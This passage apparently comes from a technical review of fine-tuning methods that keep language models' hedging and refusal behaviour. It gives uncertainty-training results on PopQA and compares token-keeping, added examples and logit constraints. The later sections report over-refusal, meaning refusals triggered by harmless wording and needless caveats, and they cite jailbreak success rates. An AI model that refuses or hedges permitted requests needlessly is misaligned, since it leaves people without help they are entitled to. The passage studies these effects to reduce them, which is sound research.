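| 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely |
| Above 0.90 | Certain |

If six of the other nine answers are consistent with "Woody Allen", the confidence is 0.67 and the training example names Woody Allen as "likely" the director. One version uses another language model to add the hedge within the sentence. A version that needs less compute appends a phrase such as "It is likely." The model then trains on these examples with ordinary SFT.

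The researchers score each answer as 1 minus the gap between how decisive it sounds and how confident the model is. They average the scores within each of ten confidence bands, then average across the bands. A model that states everything without hedging has a decisiveness of 1, so its average score in each band equals its average confidence there, and the final average is about 0.5. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

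| Version | Tülu3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, hedge appended | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FUT, hedge woven in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The improvement carried over to two other question sets, where OLMo2 13B with woven-in hedges scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy across the three sets fell by at most 3.6 points in either version. On PopQA, a second hedge vocabulary scored 0.80, against 0.78 for the original, and randomly alternating between the two also scored 0.80. Varied wording therefore didn't lower the score here, and, as with refusal openings, it may keep a selection rule from dropping every hedge at once.

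The wording is often odd. When hedges were woven into the answers, OLMo2 13B labelled 54% of its PopQA answers "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Low confidence was reasonable, since the model got only about 22% of these questions right, but "I don't know" would have been more useful. The method also can't help with errors the model makes consistently.

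Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, criticise FUT's fixed templates as repetitive. They train a model to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence, then have a second model turn the numbers into hedges. This suits a selective loss because the hedge words never pass through it, although the numbers still do.

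### Keeping tokens, adding examples or adding a constraint

Nobody has compared the three kinds of protection in one experiment, so the risks in this table are inferences.

| Protection | Extra cost | Main limitation | Risk of excess hedging or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep labelled tokens | Labelling the data once | Does nothing if the data lacks the wording | Low, though it keeps needless caveats too |
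| Add examples | Writing or generating them, and more training | The selection rule may drop their key words as well | High if the examples share superficial cues |
| Add a constraint | Predictions from the original model during training | Can't teach a behaviour that the model lacks | Moderate, because it also preserves needless refusals |

When an audit finds that a rule drops labelled tokens, the natural first choice is to keep them. The model then trains on them as it would under full SFT, so it should not become much more cautious than full SFT would make it. The kept tokens must supplement the rest of the training signal. In *CHERRY* (Kwon and Park, 2026), a company preprint, training on about two selected tokens per example cut successful jailbreaks from 23% to 4%, but the models' free writing collapsed when training included no loss over the full response.

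Adding examples is necessary when the data lacks the desired behaviour. FUT needed 15 hours to generate its data and about 2.5 hours to fine-tune each model on one high-end graphics processor. But adding examples alone is an inefficient way to compensate for a mask that drops the wrong tokens. If the rule keeps 9% of refusal-opening tokens, the dataset would need about 11 times as many refusals to train on as many opening tokens as full SFT.

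*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that training on extra refusals can also teach models to associate refusal with harmless wording that happens to appear in harmful requests. Abstention examples carry a similar risk. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), models fine-tuned to decline unanswerable questions about a scene gave identical answers to the same question in different scenes, and simple classifiers that saw only the question did just as well. Pairing each new refusal or "I don't know" with a similarly worded question that deserves an answer should reduce this risk. Mixing in unanswerable problems during reinforcement learning restored "I don't know" in most of the models tested, but somewhat reduced accuracy on answerable problems.

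A constraint suits fine-tuning on data that contains no refusals, because there are no labelled refusal tokens to keep. Wang and colleagues' PACT and Bach and Tran's logit penalty are both constraints of this kind, and Lp-Reg does something similar for unlikely words in reinforcement learning. Such a penalty may even make a model less harmful than it was before fine-tuning. After training on harmful examples with Bach and Tran's penalty holding "I" and "cannot" in place, Llama-3 gave harmful responses 4.0% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the original model. That is an improvement only if the model doesn't also refuse more harmless requests. A constraint is a poor choice for hedges unless the original model already hedges in the right places.
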